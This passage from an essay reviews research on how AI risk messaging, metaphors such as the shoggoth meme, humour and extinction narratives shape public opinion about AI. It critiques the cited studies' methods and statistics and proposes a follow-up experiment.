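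The result for loss of control was inconclusive. Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell slightly after participants read about the danger, probably because the questions changed. Participants first judged fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI, but after the reading they judged stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. A participant could therefore have become more worried and still agreed less.

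Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the group that read about danger. But the people who read neutral articles answered the same questions, so their average changes are a useful comparison.

| Topic of the questions | Neutral articles on language models, humanlike wording | Neutral articles on language models, plain wording | Articles about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.40 |
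| Testing can make AI safe | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.32 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.14 |

Agreement about losing control fell least among people who read about danger, more among those who read neutral articles about language models, and most among those who read about recommendation systems. The danger articles may therefore have increased this worry by about 0.2 points compared with the neutral articles on language models, though the gap could be due to chance. The effects on the other two topics also look larger in this comparison, at a little over half a point each.

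Participants answered immediately after reading, and those who read three alarming articles in a row could probably guess what the researchers were looking for. The experiment also can't show which of the three articles mattered most. In a separate writing task, participants described a chatbot in somewhat more humanlike terms after reading about danger. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

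Saying "shoggoth" instead of "Claude" may help Lightcone's staff avoid thinking of the model as human, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that changing vocabulary would quickly change public opinion. The articles' claims about AI mattered more than whether they described it in humanlike terms. If the same is true of memes, a drawing that conveys a frightening claim should matter more than a joke that calls a chatbot "he".

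### What Americans compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted the 11,790 usable metaphors into 20 common types.

The most common metaphors for AI were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and a brain, at about 10% each. Search engines followed at 9%, then assistants and robots at 8% each. About 4% of people chose a genie or something similarly magical, and 57 people (0.5%) chose a thief.

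None of the 20 types was a masked monster like the shoggoth. The closest were robots like the Terminator and a few dangerous animals, including a tame wolf. *The New York Times* had explained the shoggoth the month the survey began, and AI researchers were sharing it widely. It apparently didn't become a common way for Americans to describe AI, although a few people could have mentioned it without their answers forming a separate type.

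Cheng and colleagues used software to score each metaphor for human likeness, warmth and competence. For human likeness, it estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Comparing AI to a teacher counted as humanlike because "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, the software measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to lists of words, such as words for friendly or capable people.

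Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and the average warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%, all relative to their starting values. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines.

The software also seems to have misclassified some jokes. It scored "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, although the first is an idiom for being annoyed and the second is an insult, so it missed what Shifman calls stance. Such errors wouldn't necessarily create a trend if they were equally common every month, but they are a reason not to rely on software alone to judge what a meme expresses.

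People who used warmer metaphors also tended to trust AI more. Demographics, the date and the use of AI tools explained about 12% of the variation in trust. Adding metaphor type explained another 3%, and adding scores for warmth, competence and human likeness explained a further 6%. Trust was low among people who compared AI to a thief and higher among those who compared it to a god or a brain.

This doesn't show that the metaphors affected trust. Each person answered only once, and someone who already trusts AI is likely to choose a friendly comparison. A good experience with a chatbot could also explain both the trust and the metaphor. Cheng and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI only by asking which of several well-known tools they had heard of or used. They also asked for the metaphor first, which could have influenced the answers about trust. They acknowledge that the data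 can't establish causes, but advise companies to be careful with figurative language because it may affect how people use AI. The advice may be sensible, but it needs support from experiments.

They cite some research on metaphors for chatbots, but they describe a set of experiments about crime most fully. In the best-known one, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting it. Those who read the virus version were more likely to favour social reform over punishment.

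Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran the experiment again, adding a version without a metaphor, and found that the metaphors made no difference to the policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later reported finding the effect again after they updated the policy options. The effect may therefore depend on details such as the wording of the options, and it is a weak basis for predicting how monster imagery affects opinions about AI.

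*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor: A Meta-Analysis* combined many experiments on different subjects and found that metaphors changed attitudes slightly more than literal wording did, with an average correlation of 0.07. If half of all readers ended up agreeing with a message, that would mean roughly 53 or 54 in every 100 who read the metaphor and 46 or 47 who read the literal version.

A standard test needs about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Hou and colleagues compared 366 readers of humanlike wording with 352 readers of plain wording, so they could easily have missed it. They accept that a small effect may exist and could matter if millions of people read such wording every day.

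### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Many critics of the AI industry argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

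The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that their capability question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions about each.

One result from the second experiment did look like distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger, with 4,800 people, and was partly meant to check the earlier findings. In it, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily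 be chance. There was also no reliable sign that the headlines made present harms seem less likely.

The experiments provide no consistent evidence of distraction, and the largest found none. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they read. Trifunović and colleagues cite this finding as consistent with their case for ridicule. It shows that people care about the kinds of harm that jokes about AI errors expose, but not that the jokes are the reason.

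The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports the finding but omits the mixed result. According to the post, Hoes checked the claim about distraction and it "simply is not true". The paper's title is nearly as definite, so a reader would have to read the results to learn about the second experiment.

The experiments also test only part of the critics' claim. A person can rate ten dangers as serious at once, but newspapers have limited space and governments have limited budgets. Talk of extinction could therefore take money or officials' time away from present harms even if the public stayed just as worried about them.

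Trifunović and colleagues suggest that promoting extinction risk has harmed efforts to manage other risks. As evidence, they cite the 2025 AI summit in Paris, whose head dismissed apocalyptic risks as science fiction and where AI safety of any kind became a side event. But by their own account, the summit focused on promoting start-ups and on international competition, which could have pushed safety aside anyway.

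Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the threat to their own lives. They argue that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and report that tests with 1,063 people support their account. If they are right, a joke about losing a job to AI might be more likely to get people to act than a drawing of a monster.

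### Why people may discount a joke

Memes are good at attracting attention. *The Meme Is the Message* analysed 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US presidential election and found that whether an image was in a meme format predicted engagement better than whether it was made by AI. Engagement usually means comments and likes, not changes of opinion.

Research on advertising shows that humour can attract attention without persuading people. A meta-analysis of 369 correlations found that funny advertisements get more attention and improve people's mood, but make the source seem less credible. They also made people more willing to buy, but humour had a much weaker effect on whether people acted on an advertisement than on whether they noticed it. In four studies of advertising for social causes, humour had some benefits but also made serious messages seem trivial. This is a particular problem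 for jokes about extinction. One commenter on Know Your Meme worried that laypeople would dismiss the shoggoth meme for this reason.

People may also take in a joke without treating it as a reason to change their minds. In one experiment, a comic transcript was no more persuasive than a serious message at first, but its influence had grown a week later, a pattern called a sleeper effect. The researchers thought people had followed the comedy carefully but not critically, while discounting it as irrelevant to their opinions. A common explanation for sleeper effects is that people remember a message after forgetting why they dismissed it.

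Something similar could happen with the shoggoth. Someone might laugh at the drawing in March and, by April, vaguely recall hearing that chatbots hide what they really want. A researcher who surveyed people only immediately after showing them the drawing would miss this.

Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion because scholars still disagreed about whether humour helps or gets in the way. One difficulty is experimental design. Miczo and Zhao, in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most compared something funny with something that wasn't, without varying features of the joke. If a comedy sketch about AI changed more minds than a news report, the reason might be the sketch's length, performer or argument rather than its humour.

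### What may not carry over to memes

Seeing a meme once would probably affect people less than reading the articles in these experiments did. Participants in the study by Hou and colleagues took 38 minutes on average to finish the task and had to pass a test on what they had read, while someone looking at social media may see a meme for two seconds. The articles also gave reasons to worry. The first masked shoggoth meme showed only two monsters and two technical labels, so seeing it once might have no effect on someone who didn't know what RLHF was.

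People can see variants of a meme hundreds of times over several years, often from friends or colleagues they trust. An experiment with a single reading session cannot measure the effect of this repeated exposure. The effect is also hard to study outside experiments because people choose whom to follow, so those who see the most jokes about AI risk probably already worry about it or enjoy mocking people who do.

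AI researchers may react differently from the public to writing about AI risk. Hou and colleagues found that articles about the dangers of AI changed the opinions of people who hadn't studied computer science. Field found that passages about AI risk barely changed the opinions of people who knew machine learning. Field's passages were shorter and the questions were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but researchers may also have firmer opinions to begin with.

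A meme could also influence the public indirectly. Someone puzzled by the shoggoth might ask what it means and read Kevin Roose's article about it, which could change their opinion even if the drawing couldn't. This would fit the evidence that humour attracts attention and that articles about danger can affect opinions, but none of these studies tracked readers from a meme to an article.

An experiment could test both routes using @anthrupad's labelled drawing. One group would see the drawing, another would see its labels in a plain diagram, a third would read the same information in a paragraph, and a fourth would see an unrelated meme. With 800 people per group, it would need 3,200 participants, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

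The researchers would ask separately whether language models are unlike people, whether their friendly manner is superficial, and whether they have hidden goals. They would repeat the questions a week and a month later to look for a sleeper effect. They could also offer everyone a link to an article about AI risk and count how many opened it. If people who saw the monster were more likely to believe in hidden goals than people who saw the plain diagram, the difference would have to come from the picture, because the labels were the same.
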